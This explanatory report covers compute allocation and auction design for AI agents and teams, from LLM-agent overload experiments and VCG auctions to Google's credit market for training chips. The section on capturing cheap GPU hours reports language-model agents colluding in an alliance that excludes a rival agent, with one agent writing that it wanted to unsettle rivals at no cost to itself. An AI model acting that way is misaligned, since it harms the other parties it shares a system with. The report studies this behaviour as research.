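When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the group with different models and learning overloaded the system more often than the simplest group in the comparison. When there was room for more than half, its overload rate was close to zero and the simplest group had a higher rate.

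The simplest group explains much of this result. Johnson labels it as identical language models, but its figures come from a calculation in which each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N. Their average demand therefore matches the capacity, which agents in the other groups never saw. Overload under scarcity was highest for identical models with learning, also a calculated case, so diversity reduced overload among the groups that learned. The study gives good evidence that random requests with a well-calibrated probability can outperform learning agents when capacity is scarce, but much weaker evidence that diversity itself does harm.

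On this reading, the study is consistent with the two-server experiment. Ezaki and colleagues' agents failed because the same input led nearly all of them to the same choice. Johnson's coin-flipping agents are also identical, but each flips its own coin, which has the same effect as a private number. In both studies, giving each agent its own source of variation helped.

Agents can still move together even when they run on different models. In one version of Johnson's experiment, agents could join others with similar tendencies, and they usually split into two opposing blocs of three with one agent left over. A bloc of three overloads a system with room for two but fits into one with room for four. Compared with learning agents that did not form groups, these blocs reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful.

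The experiments also differ in what an agent can do instead of joining the crowd. In the two-server experiment, an agent could use server B and finish its job, so agents completed more work when they spread out. Johnson's agents could only hold back, and avoiding overload often left capacity unused. With seven agents and room for one, the coin-flipping group overloads the system in 26% of rounds and makes no requests in another 34%. Even this group, the best in that comparison, would therefore waste much of a GPU's time. Mixing models may weaken collusion in some markets, but it does not replace a rule for assigning capacity.

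### Capturing the cheap hours

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would shut a rival out of a cheap period. Agents A, B and C queued in that order for one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24, and each stage had to fit within one of these periods. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for a first stage in the cheap period, and earned $500 for completing that stage.

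Agents need the cheap hours to finish, because the second stage costs $600 at the higher price, more than any agent has. If the agents take turns, their first stages use 18 of the cheap hours. The remaining two are too few for a second stage, so no agent finishes.

An agent that had just completed a stage could also move one other agent to the front of the queue and go to the back itself, which Huang and colleagues call a guarantee. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to form an alliance. A moved C ahead of B, C then did the same for A, and A helped C again. The order A, C, A, C used exactly 20 hours, so A and C finished their jobs but B could not.

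A used the guarantee in four of six trials and never chose B, which was next in line anyway. In its written reasoning, A described C as an ally in some trials, and in others wrote that it expected no gain and wanted to unsettle its rivals "at no cost to me". Huang and colleagues report that C then helped A in four of the six trials and B in two, although A had promoted C in only four.

With a fee of $80 per guarantee, the alliance broke down after the order A, C, A, because A had finished its job and had no reason to pay the fee to help C. Huang and colleagues report that agents monopolised the cheap tier less often with the fee, but they give no count for each price.

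But the fee did not help B. When A finished, four cheap hours were left and B was next. B's first stage needed six hours and would have cost $900 at the higher price. C's second stage would have fitted into the four hours, but C was behind B. Under these rules, one job finished instead of two, and the four cheap hours went unused. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the definition of monopolisation, which requires the favoured agents to use up all the cheap hours.

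The alliance was therefore less wasteful than it looks. Twenty hours can hold at most two ten-hour jobs, and two were finished. The harm was that the agents excluded B because of its place in the queue, and would have done so even if its job had been the most valuable of the three.

Agents can also lose access even when no alliance forms against them. In Mori and Johnson's experiments, 38 of the 154 agents made requests in only 20% of rounds on average. Their longest wait without success averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. Cautious prompts often led to these infrequent requests, so a prompt that protects the system from overload can leave the agent's owner with nothing. Owners who notice this will have a reason to remove the prompt.

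Johnson's finding that some agents profit while the system fails depends on how the game awards points. With room for one request, the agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of the time, even though the system was overloaded in about 92% of rounds. An agent could obtain the resource only in the other 8%, so most of those wins must have come from holding back during an overload. Holding back earned a point in the game, but it would not give a GPU buyer any computing.

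### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Randomisation has the strongest support, because Ezaki and colleagues measured its effect on finished jobs and repeated the test with several current models. Engineers already use a similar method, adding random delays to retries so that programs that failed together do not all try again at once. The private numbers worked without communication between agents, but agents would have to follow the rule even when another choice suited them better. A seller can avoid that problem by drawing the numbers and assigning the servers itself.

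Giving agents more information had mixed results. It helped them discover that a server had recovered, but telling Haiku how many competitors it had did not lead it to spread out its requests, and traffic figures made Luna's agents swing from one server to the other. Instructions to avoid overloading the five-service system had a limited effect because each agent still gained by requesting more.

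Priced priority has had only a weak test. The $80 fee was the same however much B lost, and it bought a better place for an agent other than the one that paid. The result is a reason for caution about flat fees in a badly designed queue, but it is weak evidence about auctions in which agents bid for their own place.

Several other remedies in these studies are still proposals. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that sees all waiting jobs and assigns each to a server, and propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduler that has the same information. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of a request while simple software makes the random choice. Huang and colleagues recommend audits, fairness rules and payments that reward honest reports, but did not test any of these in the GPU queue or on the shared server.

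Prices may also have to be combined with an assignment rule. If nine identical agents all respond to prices in the same way, they all stay at server A when its surcharge is small and all move to server B when it is large. Separate auctions for each server could cause the same crowding, since agents would have to guess where the others will bid. A single auction for both servers avoids this because the seller sees every bid before assigning jobs.

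## Truthful payments and why linked resources make them hard

A seller that sees every bid before assigning jobs can choose the best combination, but only if the bids reflect what the jobs are worth. Some payment rules make an honest bid the best strategy for every agent, and they work well as long as each extra GPU is worth no more to an agent than the one before. When a job needs several linked GPUs, the same rules can leave the seller with no income and reward an agent for bidding under two names. The best allocation also becomes much harder to compute.

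### Charging a winner for what the others lose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which takes its name from three economists, extends the second-price auction to any number of items. Each agent reports what every set of items would be worth to it. The seller chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

payment = value the others could have had without the agent − value the others get with it

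When only one GPU is available, the runner-up would have won it if the winner had not bid. The winner therefore pays the value the runner-up loses, which is the second-highest bid.

In the earlier two-GPU example, A would pay 10 for the pair, B would pay 6 for one GPU and C would pay 5 for one. If all three report truthfully, B and C win. Without B, the best allocation would give both GPUs to A, for a value of 10. With B taking part, the other bidders get a value of only 5, all of it C's. B therefore pays 10 − 5 = 5, and by the same rule C pays 10 − 6 = 4. Each gains 1, and the seller receives 9.

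The proof that truth is the best strategy takes a few lines. An agent's profit is its own value minus its payment, which equals

(its own value + the others' reported value) − value the others could have had without it

The agent's report does not affect the last term. The seller maximises the total reported value, so if the agent reports its real value, the seller maximises the sum in brackets. A false report cannot increase that sum. This holds whatever the others report and however many chips a job needs.

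The proof fails if the seller does not find the best allocation, or if an agent controls more than one set of bids. It also assumes that agents know their own values. *MarketBench* tested six language models on 93 software tasks. Auctions based on the models' own estimates of success and cost produced different allocations from auctions based on full information.

### Why the seller can end up with nothing

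Higher bids can reduce the seller's income under VCG. Suppose A still bids 10 for the pair, while B bids b and C bids c, each no more than 10 and together more than 10. B pays 10 − c and C pays 10 − b, so

seller's income = 20 − (b + c)

The seller receives 9 when B and C bid 6 and 5, 4 when they both bid 8, and nothing when they both bid 10. If C stayed away while B bid 10, the seller's income would rise from 0 to 10. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, gives the same example with radio licences worth $2 billion.

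A has good reason to object when B and C pay nothing, because it would have paid the seller 5 for the pair, and both A and the seller would have preferred that deal. Ausubel and Milgrom's test of a competitive outcome is that no group that includes the seller can do better by trading among themselves.

The rule can also discourage useful cooperation between buyers. If B and C value a GPU at 10 each, they pay nothing as separate bidders but 10 as a single bidder, so they would combine their jobs only if this added more than 10 to their joint value.

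These problems disappear if A values each GPU at 5 on its own instead of needing the pair. B and C then pay 5 each, because each keeps A from getting a GPU worth 5. More generally, the problems do not arise if the items are substitutes for every agent, which means that a higher price for one item never makes an agent want less of another. Identical GPUs meet this condition if each extra one is worth no more than the last. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that the condition is also close to necessary. If even one agent may have values that violate it, the others can have values that produce all of these problems. An agent whose job needs 64 linked chips violates it, because a higher price for some of the chips can make the agent stop wanting the rest.

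### One agent under two names

Suppose A bids 10 for the pair and its only rival, D, values each GPU at 3 and the pair at 6. A should win. But D can enter under two names and bid 10 for one GPU under each. The two bids total 20, so both names win. Judged by their bids, the other bidders would get a value of 10 without the first name, and they still get 10 with it because the second name wins a GPU. The first name therefore pays nothing, and neither does the second. D gets both GPUs for free, and welfare is 6 instead of 10.

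Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call these false-name bids. In some cases they change only the payments. If an agent values each of two items at 7 and its rival values only the pair, at 12, the agent wins both and pays 12. If it bids under two names, it still wins both but pays 5 for each item, or 10 in total.

The trick is risky if the agent cannot predict its rivals' bids, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out. Suppose another agent bids 8 for a single GPU. D's two names still win, but each now keeps that agent from getting a GPU it values at 8, so D pays 16 for a pair it values at 6. Uncertainty may therefore protect a busy auction better than one for a large linked block, where an agent can often guess who else will bid.

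Yokoo and colleagues proved that if agents can use several names, no auction for multiple items can always choose the efficient allocation and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. The proof uses three situations, shown here with a rival that wants only the pair and values it at 12.

- Two separate agents each value one GPU at 10. They should win, and each would still win if its value were anything above 2. A truthful rule therefore cannot charge either of them more than about 2.
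- One agent values each GPU at 10 and the pair at 20. It should win both. It could enter as two agents and pay about 4 in total, so a rule that gives it no reason to do so cannot charge it more than 4.
- One agent values each GPU at 3 and the pair at 6. The rival should win. But if the agent claims to value each GPU at 10, it gets both for about 4 and gains 2.

In the last case the agent does better by lying, so the rule cannot be truthful. The only assumption is that an honest agent never loses money by taking part.

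Giving up some efficiency does not help much in the worst case. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) recounts a proof that, under some minor assumptions, a rule for selling m different items that is safe against false names cannot guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible welfare. The limit is 67% for two items and 3% for 64. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), Yokoo and colleagues proposed a rule that is safe against false names but not always efficient. In their simulations, it produced more welfare than the simplest safe method, which is to sell everything as one bundle.

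Two separate agents can use the same trick. Suppose B and C each value a GPU at only 2.50, so that A should win. If each bids 10, both win and pay nothing. Neither has a reason to back out, because each gets a free GPU as long as the other bids 10. In a first-price auction, by contrast, an agent that has agreed to bid low can gain by outbidding its partner. Bidding 10 without the other agent's cooperation is risky, though. If B bids 10 and C bids its real value of 2.50, both still win, but B pays 7.50 for a GPU it values at 2.50.

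Losing bidders cannot profit from such a scheme when the items are substitutes, but winners still can. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two agents with different favourites each value their favourite item at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. If they bid truthfully, each wins its favourite and pays 8. If each pretends to have no use for the other's favourite, both pay nothing. The seller loses 16, but welfare is unchanged.

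### Checking who is bidding

Verifying bidders' identities would remove the false-name problem. Yokoo and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to identify every participant on the internet, where a new email address was enough to create another bidder. But a company that sells a month of linked GPUs can ask for a registered business, a contract and a payment record, and these checks cost little compared with the sale.

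The seller has to verify who owns each bidding agent, not just the agent's software. One owner can run many agents, each with its own account, and may have honest reasons for it. The seller could treat all of an owner's agents as one bidder when it calculates payments, but it would still need to detect subsidiaries and brokers that bid for the same company. eBay bans bids under false identities and looks for suspicious bidding patterns, yet *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) describes such bids as a continuing concern.

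Identity checks do not stop two real companies from agreeing to bid 10 each, and they do not help a seller that wants more income. Identities are easiest to verify inside one organisation, but Google does not use VCG in its internal market for training chips.

### When dependencies cross

The truthfulness proof also requires the seller to find the best allocation, and how hard this is depends on which resources the jobs share. Lovén and colleagues studied services built in layers. A traffic-alert service, for example, may need camera feeds, a processing step near the street and a model in a distant data centre, each with limited capacity.

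Suppose a network link supports services 1 to 4, one rack of machines supports services 1 and 2, and a second rack supports service 3. These sets of services are laminar, meaning that any two either have nothing in common or one contains the other. If service 2 also needs the second rack, that rack's set becomes services 2 and 3. The two racks' sets now cross, because they share service 2 but neither contains the other.

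With a laminar structure, a greedy rule finds the efficient allocation. The seller goes through the jobs from most to least valuable and accepts each one that still fits. This works if every job uses one unit of each component it needs, because accepting a job then never pushes out more than one other job. The feasible allocations form a polymatroid, a set defined by capacity limits with diminishing returns. The seller can quickly compute the allocation and charge truthful VCG payments.

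When lists cross, one job can block two others. The two-GPU example has this structure if B can use only the first GPU and C only the second. The first GPU's list is then A and B, the second's is A and C, and the lists cross at A. The greedy rule accepts A at 10, which leaves no room for B or C, so welfare is 10 instead of 11.

Honest bidding is then no longer the best strategy. If B claims that its job is worth 11, the greedy rule accepts B first, skips A and accepts C. Under the VCG formula, B pays 10 − 5 = 5 for a GPU worth 6, so it gains 1 by lying. With an exact allocation, B would have won the GPU at the same price by telling the truth.

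Lovén and colleagues simulated this with eight components, four of which were services agents could buy. Some runs used a tree-shaped (laminar) structure, and others added a single crossing. When 90 agents demanded about a third more than the main bottleneck could supply, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds with the crossing and in none without it. At medium demand, it missed in 1.3% of rounds with the crossing.

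The greedy rule lost less than 0.7% of the maximum welfare on average, and it achieved 95.3% of the maximum even in the worst of 2,000 rounds. The effect on honesty was larger. A search across 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity found no profitable lies with laminar structures. With the crossing, an agent could gain by lying at 13 of the 20, exactly those where the greedy rule was inexact.

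Truthful payments are still possible when there is a crossing. The researchers computed the exact optimum for comparison, so a seller with a system this small could also compute it and charge VCG payments based on it. But for large systems with arbitrary dependencies, no known method finds the optimum quickly in every case.

Administrative rules can create crossings too. When Lovén and colleagues gave two services in different parts of the tree one shared budget, the greedy rule missed the optimum in 14.4% of rounds. Two teams that use separate GPU clusters but share one quota could cause the same problem. Splitting the budget removed the crossing, but the system then handled about 10 fewer units of work per round, out of roughly 90.

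An intermediary can also repair the problem by managing the crossing components and selling a simpler package that it can always deliver. This restored exact allocation of what the intermediary offered. With the crossing, the system handled about 18 fewer units of work per round, and welfare fell by about 3 percentage points of the benchmark, more than the greedy rule had lost. When the intermediary also smoothed its prices over time, the repair slightly raised welfare. The stronger argument for the repair is therefore that agents can bid honestly.

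### Posted prices against an adjusting market

Lovén and colleagues also tested a market that adjusted prices to try to balance demand with capacity, then admitted the tasks with the highest reported gains. They compared it with a posted price that a seller resets each round according to demand. The six settings covered three dependency structures, each with and without an intermediary.

At high demand, the posted price led in four of the six settings, by up to 3.9 percentage points of the benchmark, and the market led in the other two by about 1 point. At medium demand, the market led in all six. Which one leads depends partly on how strongly congestion slows the system, which the team set to match a small test that ran a real language model on a single machine.

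The comparison assumes honest reports, which favours the market because a posted price does not need them. In separate tests, agents could gain by lying even with the tree structure, at 12 of 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity. They usually overstated their values by 10% to 30% to gain priority. A seller that expects strategic agents and high demand may therefore lose little by posting a price and adjusting it often.

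The theory covers tasks that each need one package of services, and it guarantees honesty only within a single round. A training run that needs 64 chips fits only if the seller offers all 64 as one package. Sellers must then decide in advance how to divide their machines into packages, a decision the auction would make if buyers could bid on bundles.

### Too much computing per answer

A truthful auction can also correct how much computing goes into each answer. Many language models give better answers if they reason longer or produce several answers and keep the best. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies selling answers can profit by using more computing than the improvement is worth, because customers pay for the amount used.

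In the paper's example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and every provider charges 25% more than its cost. Provider 1 can reach 70% accuracy for $0.25 or 90% for $1. Provider 2 can reach 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10. At 70% accuracy, provider 1 produces $1.40 of value at a cost of $0.25, so welfare is $1.15. At 90%, welfare is only $0.80, but provider 1's profit rises from about 6 cents to 25 cents, and the user still prefers it to provider 2. Provider 1 therefore chooses 90%, which uses four times as much computing and reduces welfare by 30%.

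Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction, in which providers compete to serve the user. Each bids a quality and a price, and the one that offers the most value after its price wins. The user then pays

payment = value of the winner's quality − net value offered by the second-best provider

A provider earns the most by choosing the setting with the highest welfare and bidding its cost. In the example, provider 1 offers a net value of $1.15 and provider 2 offers $0.50. Provider 1 wins at the lower setting and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Its profit is $0.65, compared with $0.30 at the higher setting. The user gets $0.50, less than the $0.55 they would get in the ordinary market, so the provider receives the whole gain in this case.

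The team measured the accuracy and token use of small open models and simulated both markets on school-level mathematics questions. One simulation had nine models without built-in reasoning, which could each produce up to 64 answers and submit the best. The other had three reasoning models. The table gives averages in dollars per thousand questions.

| Models | Rule | Price | User's gain | Providers' profit | Welfare |
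|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine without reasoning | Pay for computing | 1.20 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Nine without reasoning | Auction | 0.32 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| Three with reasoning | Pay for computing | 0.18 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Three with reasoning | Auction | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 7.4 |

With the nine models, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to 2. The ordinary market's welfare was 16% below the maximum possible when users choose their own providers. The auction raised welfare above that maximum because it also sent every question to the best provider. With the reasoning models, the ordinary market was only 0.6% below the corresponding maximum, so overspending is not always a serious problem.

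The result depends on assumptions about profit margins and the value of accuracy, and on a platform that can check the quality of answers, since a provider could otherwise win by exaggerating it. Providers that would earn less in the auction may refuse to join, although the researchers suggest they might join if enough users moved to it. The simulation includes the cost of extra computing but not the delays it causes other users when GPUs are scarce, so it may understate the benefit of using less computing.

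### Auctions along a chain of agents

Second prices create a different difficulty when agents resell partly finished work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, an agent buys the current state of a task, works on it and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward, so earlier agents earn money only from the prices later agents pay.

The price that earlier agents receive guides them well only if it reflects what their work is worth to the next buyer. Under a second-price rule, the buyer pays only the second-highest bid. The platform can pay the seller the highest bid and cover the difference itself, or pass on only what the buyer paid.

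The researchers tested both versions in a simulated chain of translators, with one agent for each pair of languages and a final reward of $1. At one step, the only interested buyer bid $0.88 and paid nothing because it had no rival. In the first version, the platform had to pay the seller $0.88. In the second, the seller received nothing, could not cover its costs and went out of business, which left the agents before it with fewer buyers. The failure then spread back along the chain.

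A first-price rule did no better with a single buyer, which lowered its bid to almost nothing. When several agents with slightly different costs competed at each step, enough money reached the earlier agents, and the chain found the cheap route without subsidies. Under the first-price rule, this worked for two of the four bidding algorithms with two agents per step, and for all four with four agents per step. The researchers used the first-price rule in their later tests because it never requires a subsidy.

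In one of those tests, agents searched separate document collections and sold what they found to an agent that wrote the answer. They succeeded in 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same language model. A controller with a stronger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. With a different bidding algorithm, the agents succeeded in only 40% of tasks, so their success depended in large part on how they learned to bid.

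Truthful two-sided markets generally need a subsidy. Ausubel and Milgrom quote Vickrey's 1961 warning that an agency running such a market would pay suppliers more than it collected from buyers. Suppose a GPU exchange has one buyer with a value of 10 and one hardware owner with a cost of 3. Under VCG, the buyer pays 3 and the owner receives 10, so the exchange loses 7 on the trade.

### Truthful rules compared with simpler ones

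Winners in a first-price auction can check their payment, because it equals their bid. In a second-price auction, they have to trust the seller. If B bids 6 for one GPU and C bids 5, B should pay 5, but a dishonest seller could invent a bid of 5.90 and charge B that instead. VCG payments are even harder to check because they depend on everyone's bids. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* notes that Google has been sued over claims that it manipulated advertising auctions in ways that resemble this. Similarly, buyers of Amazon's spare machines could not tell whether a rival's bid or a hidden reserve price had set their payment.

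Honest bids also give the seller valuable information. A seller that learns B's jobs are worth 6 can set a reserve price of 5.90 in the next auction. An agent that expects this has a reason to bid below its true value even under a truthful rule, because the proof covers only one auction. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that encryption can let bidders verify a result without anyone seeing the bids. This would help with both concerns but complicate the system.

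VCG requires more computation than a rule that charges winners their own bids. The seller has to find the best allocation once with all bidders and again with each winner removed in turn, so 100 winners mean solving 101 problems. If the seller only approximates the best allocation, bidders can gain by misreporting their values, as the crossing example shows. Approximation does less harm in first-price bundle auctions, where the welfare guarantee shrinks gradually as the allocation rule gets worse.

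Ausubel and Milgrom wrote that low revenue ruled out VCG for most practical uses. But their own results also show that, if agents' values are independent, no other auction that is always efficient and takes no money from losers earns more on average. A seller that wants more revenue must therefore accept sometimes giving the GPUs to the wrong job. That may be worthwhile for a GPU company that has to pay for new machines, especially if most of its customers need linked chips.

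Spending limits also make honest bidding harder. Suppose two GPUs are for sale and an agent values one at 10 and both at 20, but the seller rejects any bid above the agent's spending limit of 12. A second agent bids 8 for one GPU, and a third may bid 11 for one or not bid at all. If the third doesn't bid, the first agent should win both GPUs, which requires bidding less than 4 for a single one. If the third bids 11, the first should win one GPU, which requires bidding more than 8 for it. The first agent would pay only 8 in either case, well within its limit, but it cannot know in advance which bid to make.

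Posted and first prices are easy to explain, but bidders in a first-price auction must still work out how far below their value to bid. Under a truthful rule, an agent needs only the instruction to report its value, provided it believes that instruction. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, under rules that match participants by their stated preferences, language models followed truthful designs more consistently than people do. It recommends publishing plain descriptions of a rule and its properties for models to draw on. The wording needs care, because Claude Sonnet 5 made large errors when researchers described a second-price rule in an unfamiliar way.

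For identical GPUs, an open auction avoids several of these problems. Ausubel's *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* describes an auction in which the price rises and agents state how many units they want. An agent secures a unit at the current price as soon as its rivals' combined demand leaves one unclaimed. Suppose two GPUs are for sale. The first agent values one GPU at 8 and an additional one at 6. The second agent wants only one GPU and values it at 7, and the third wants only one and values it at 4. When the price reaches 4, the third agent drops out. The first agent's rivals now want only one GPU, so it secures the other for 4. When the price reaches 6, the first agent no longer wants an additional GPU, so the second agent secures the remaining one for 6.

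The payments are the same as under VCG, but no winner has to reveal how much more it would have paid. Agents with spending limits can also reduce their requests as the price rises. Buyers may still complain that identical GPUs cost 4 and 6. The method requires that each extra GPU be worth no more than the last, so it does not work for an agent that needs all 64 chips of a linked block.

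## Credit markets inside an organisation: Google's system for training chips

A company that divides its chips among its own teams does not need to earn money from them, so it can give each team credits to bid with. Google allocates several hundred thousand training chips this way through a system called Quota Marketplace, which kept more of its chips in use than a conventional pool of similar size. But the proof that the system is efficient assumes that no team can affect prices, and its designers describe two ways of cheating it that have no simple remedy.

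### Why teams pay in credits

In Google's conventional pools, administrators assign chips to teams every quarter or half-year. If a team's needs jump before the next assignment, it has to ask for more, and the administrators must take the chips from another team. Fixed shares protect every team's access but don't reflect when each team needs its chips most. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) lists computing capacity among the resources that an organisation may not want to sell for cash. With credits, a team can still spend heavily on an urgent job, but it then has less to spend later.

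Credits are also easier to hand out than chips. An administrator assigning chips has to choose a type and a location for each team, whereas credits buy any type anywhere. Sivan and colleagues add that credits are not zero-sum, because an administrator can create more for one team without taking any from another. But chips are still limited, so giving one team more credits raises prices and reduces what the other teams' credits can buy. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which team gives up which chips.

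Chips are scarce even at Google. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes Google's researchers competing for chips that the company also sells to Anthropic and Meta.

### Karma and the teams that used less

Many computer systems share capacity by max-min fairness. In each round, every team gets an equal share, except that no team gets more than it requests, and the others divide what is left over. The rule ignores what teams received or lent in earlier rounds. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three teams each contribute one chip to a pool. Teams 1 and 2 want two chips in each of three rounds. Team 3 wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. Teams 1 and 2 each get 1.5 chips in each of the first two rounds and one in the third, for a total of 4. Team 3 gets a total of one, in the third round,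 although it lent its own chip in the first two.

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) uses credits to correct this. In every round, the system guarantees each team a fraction α of its fair share of the chips. The rest of that share goes into a common pool, and the team receives free credits for it. A team also earns a credit for each unneeded chip from its guaranteed share that another team uses. Each chip a team borrows costs one credit, and when there are too few chips, the team with the most credits comes first. With α at zero, team 3 in the example would get all three chips in the last round, and every team would end up with three in total.

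The researchers tested Karma on computer memory, not GPUs, using the recorded demands of 100 customers of the data company Snowflake. Under max-min fairness, the best-off user had four times as much of its demand met as the worst-off. Karma reduced the ratio to 1.5. Both rules kept about 95% of the memory in use.

Karma also discourages hoarding. In one test, some users always claimed at least their fair share, even when they needed less. When they switched to honest requests, the share of their demand that the system met rose by 17% to 60%, because they earned credits for what they gave up. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that a user can never gain by asking for more than it needs. Asking for less can raise its total by at most half, and only if it knows everyone's future demands. With ten users, a user that guesses those demands wrong could end up with a sixth of what it would have got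 by asking honestly. The proofs cover only the version in which α is zero.

That version can leave a team worse off than if it had kept its own chips. Suppose two teams own one chip each. In the first round, team 1 uses one chip and team 2 needs none. In the second round, both want two. Karma then gives team 1 only half a chip because of its earlier use, even though nobody else wanted that chip. Team 1 gets 1.5 chips over the two rounds, when it could have had 2 by keeping its own.

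Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule called LendRecoup that avoids this by tracking what teams actually lend to each other. Lenders get priority until they have recovered what they lent. But Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no rule that treats all teams alike can give lenders this priority, use the chips fully and make honesty every team's best long-run strategy all at once. LendRecoup only partly achieves the last of these, so a team that plans ahead may gain by misreporting its needs.

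### When one job is more urgent than another

Karma's credits record how much a team has used, but not how valuable that use was. Sivan and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with two teams that share two chips for two rounds and request both chips in each round. For team 1, a chip is worth 1 in the first round and almost nothing in the second. For team 2, the values are reversed. A rule based only on requests and past use gives each team one chip per round, so each gets a total value of about 1 over the two rounds. If team 1 had both chips in the first round and team 2 had both in the second, each would get 2.

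Prices lead to the better allocation. If each team has 2 credits, it spends both in the round it cares about and gets both chips for 1 credit each.

The teams could reach the same result under Karma by requesting nothing in the round that matters less to them. But holding back can waste chips. Suppose that in the first round a chip is worth 0.4 to team 1 and nothing to team 2, while in the second round a chip is worth 1 to both. If team 1 uses the two chips in the first round, it gains 0.8 but loses its claim to a chip worth 1 in the second, so it does better to leave them idle. Each team then ends up with 1, although team 1 could have had 1.8 without leaving team 2 worse off. With flexible prices, team 1 would have paid almost nothing for chips that nobody else wanted.

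### From credits to bids

Sivan and colleagues published the design of Quota Marketplace in July 2026. Senior administrators first give each business unit a market weight, which sets its total purchasing power. The unit pays for this weight in real money that it could have spent on staff or equipment. Its own administrators then create credits and pay them to teams as regular income. The system converts the credits of different business units into a common currency:

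value of one credit = unit's market weight / credits the unit creates per hour

If a business unit has a weight of 60 and creates 600 credits an hour, each credit is worth 0.1. If it doubles the number of credits, each is worth 0.05 and the unit's total purchasing power is still 60. A unit can therefore shift chips between its own teams by creating credits, but it cannot take chips from another unit that way.

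Engineers submit jobs much as they did before, and each job joins its team's priority queue. An automated bidder supplied by Google works down the queue, estimating each job's cost and leaving out jobs whose price limit is too low. It keeps the team's total bid below a set multiple of the team's income, then divides the spending among the types of chip the team's jobs need. Most users keep the default settings except when prices are volatile, so a single program largely determines how thousands of people bid.

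### Finding the price

For each type of chip, the bidder submits the number of chips the team wants and the total credits it will spend on them. Each team then gets

chips = min(demand, bid / price)

The system looks for the lowest price at which the teams' allocations do not exceed the supply. In the example below, three teams want 130 chips but only 100 are available.

| Team | Chips wanted | Credits bid | Chips received at a price of 2 | Credits charged |
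|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Team B could afford 30 chips but wants only 20, so it keeps 20 of its credits. A and C share the other 80 chips in proportion to their bids. At any lower price, the teams would receive more than 100 chips in total.

If Google suddenly needs 20 of these chips to serve customers, the system repeats the calculation with 80. The price rises to 2.67, A gets 37.5 chips and C gets 22.5, while B still gets 20. Nobody has to negotiate the cut or change any team's credits. (The formula treats chips as divisible. Real jobs need whole ones.)

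Some business units also own chips, which lower the price their teams pay. A unit that owns 100 chips and buys another 300 at 2 credits each charges its teams 1.50 credits for each of the 400, just enough to cover the purchase.

Google recalculates prices and allocations about once a minute. Every five minutes, it pays out income and charges teams for the chips their jobs have occupied since the last charge. A separate scheduler places the jobs on machines, but it cannot always use what the market has allocated. In about 10% of cases, there is not enough capacity at the location a job needs. In about 1%, there are enough free chips but not in the connected shape the job requires. The market does not account for shape because doing so would make the calculation much harder.

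### What Google measured

Quota Marketplace covers a double-digit percentage of Google's machine-learning chips and has several thousand daily users. Sivan and colleagues compared it with a conventional pool for one popular type of chip. Each pool had hundreds of thousands of chips.

| Average share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied by any job | 93% | 75% |
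| Occupied by jobs without priority | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| Occupied by prioritised jobs (the difference) | 87% | 41.5% |

Jobs without priority run on whatever chips are free, which the researchers liken to assigning chips at random. The share of chips running prioritised work was therefore about twice as high in the marketplace.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference the market caused, because Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random. Jobs that can pause and resume suit a market with changing allocations, and they may also be easier to fit into gaps. Occupancy also does not measure welfare, because a chip counts as occupied whether its job is urgent or nearly worthless. Some of the jobs without priority may have been useful. Google published no estimate of what the jobs in either pool were worth.

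A second gain came from chips that Google had previously kept in reserve. The company holds spare capacity for surges in customer traffic, and new chips often arrive weeks before the business unit that ordered them is due to start paying. Google could lend both kinds to the marketplace because it can return chips within minutes. Over ten weeks, these chips increased the marketplace's capacity by at least 25% at all times. This gain depends on returning chips quickly, so a system without prices might achieve much of it if it could do the same.

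The clearest evidence that prices affected behaviour came when Google introduced a new type of chip. It was cheap at first because few teams had adapted their software to it. Teams learned of the low price through the dashboard, chats and emails, and the price soon rose almost to that of a comparable older chip. Use of the new chips closely followed supply in the marketplace but lagged well behind it in a conventional pool that received the same type.

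Changing prices also have a cost. The marketplace interrupts jobs somewhat more often than a fixed allocation does.

### What the theorems promise

Sivan and colleagues proved that their market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one team better off without making another worse off. Suppose another allocation were better for team 1 and no worse for anyone else. At the market's prices, team 1's new chips must cost more than its old ones, or it would have bought them already. For the same reason, the other teams' new chips must cost at least as much as their old ones. The new allocation would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because both allocations consist of the same chips at the same prices.

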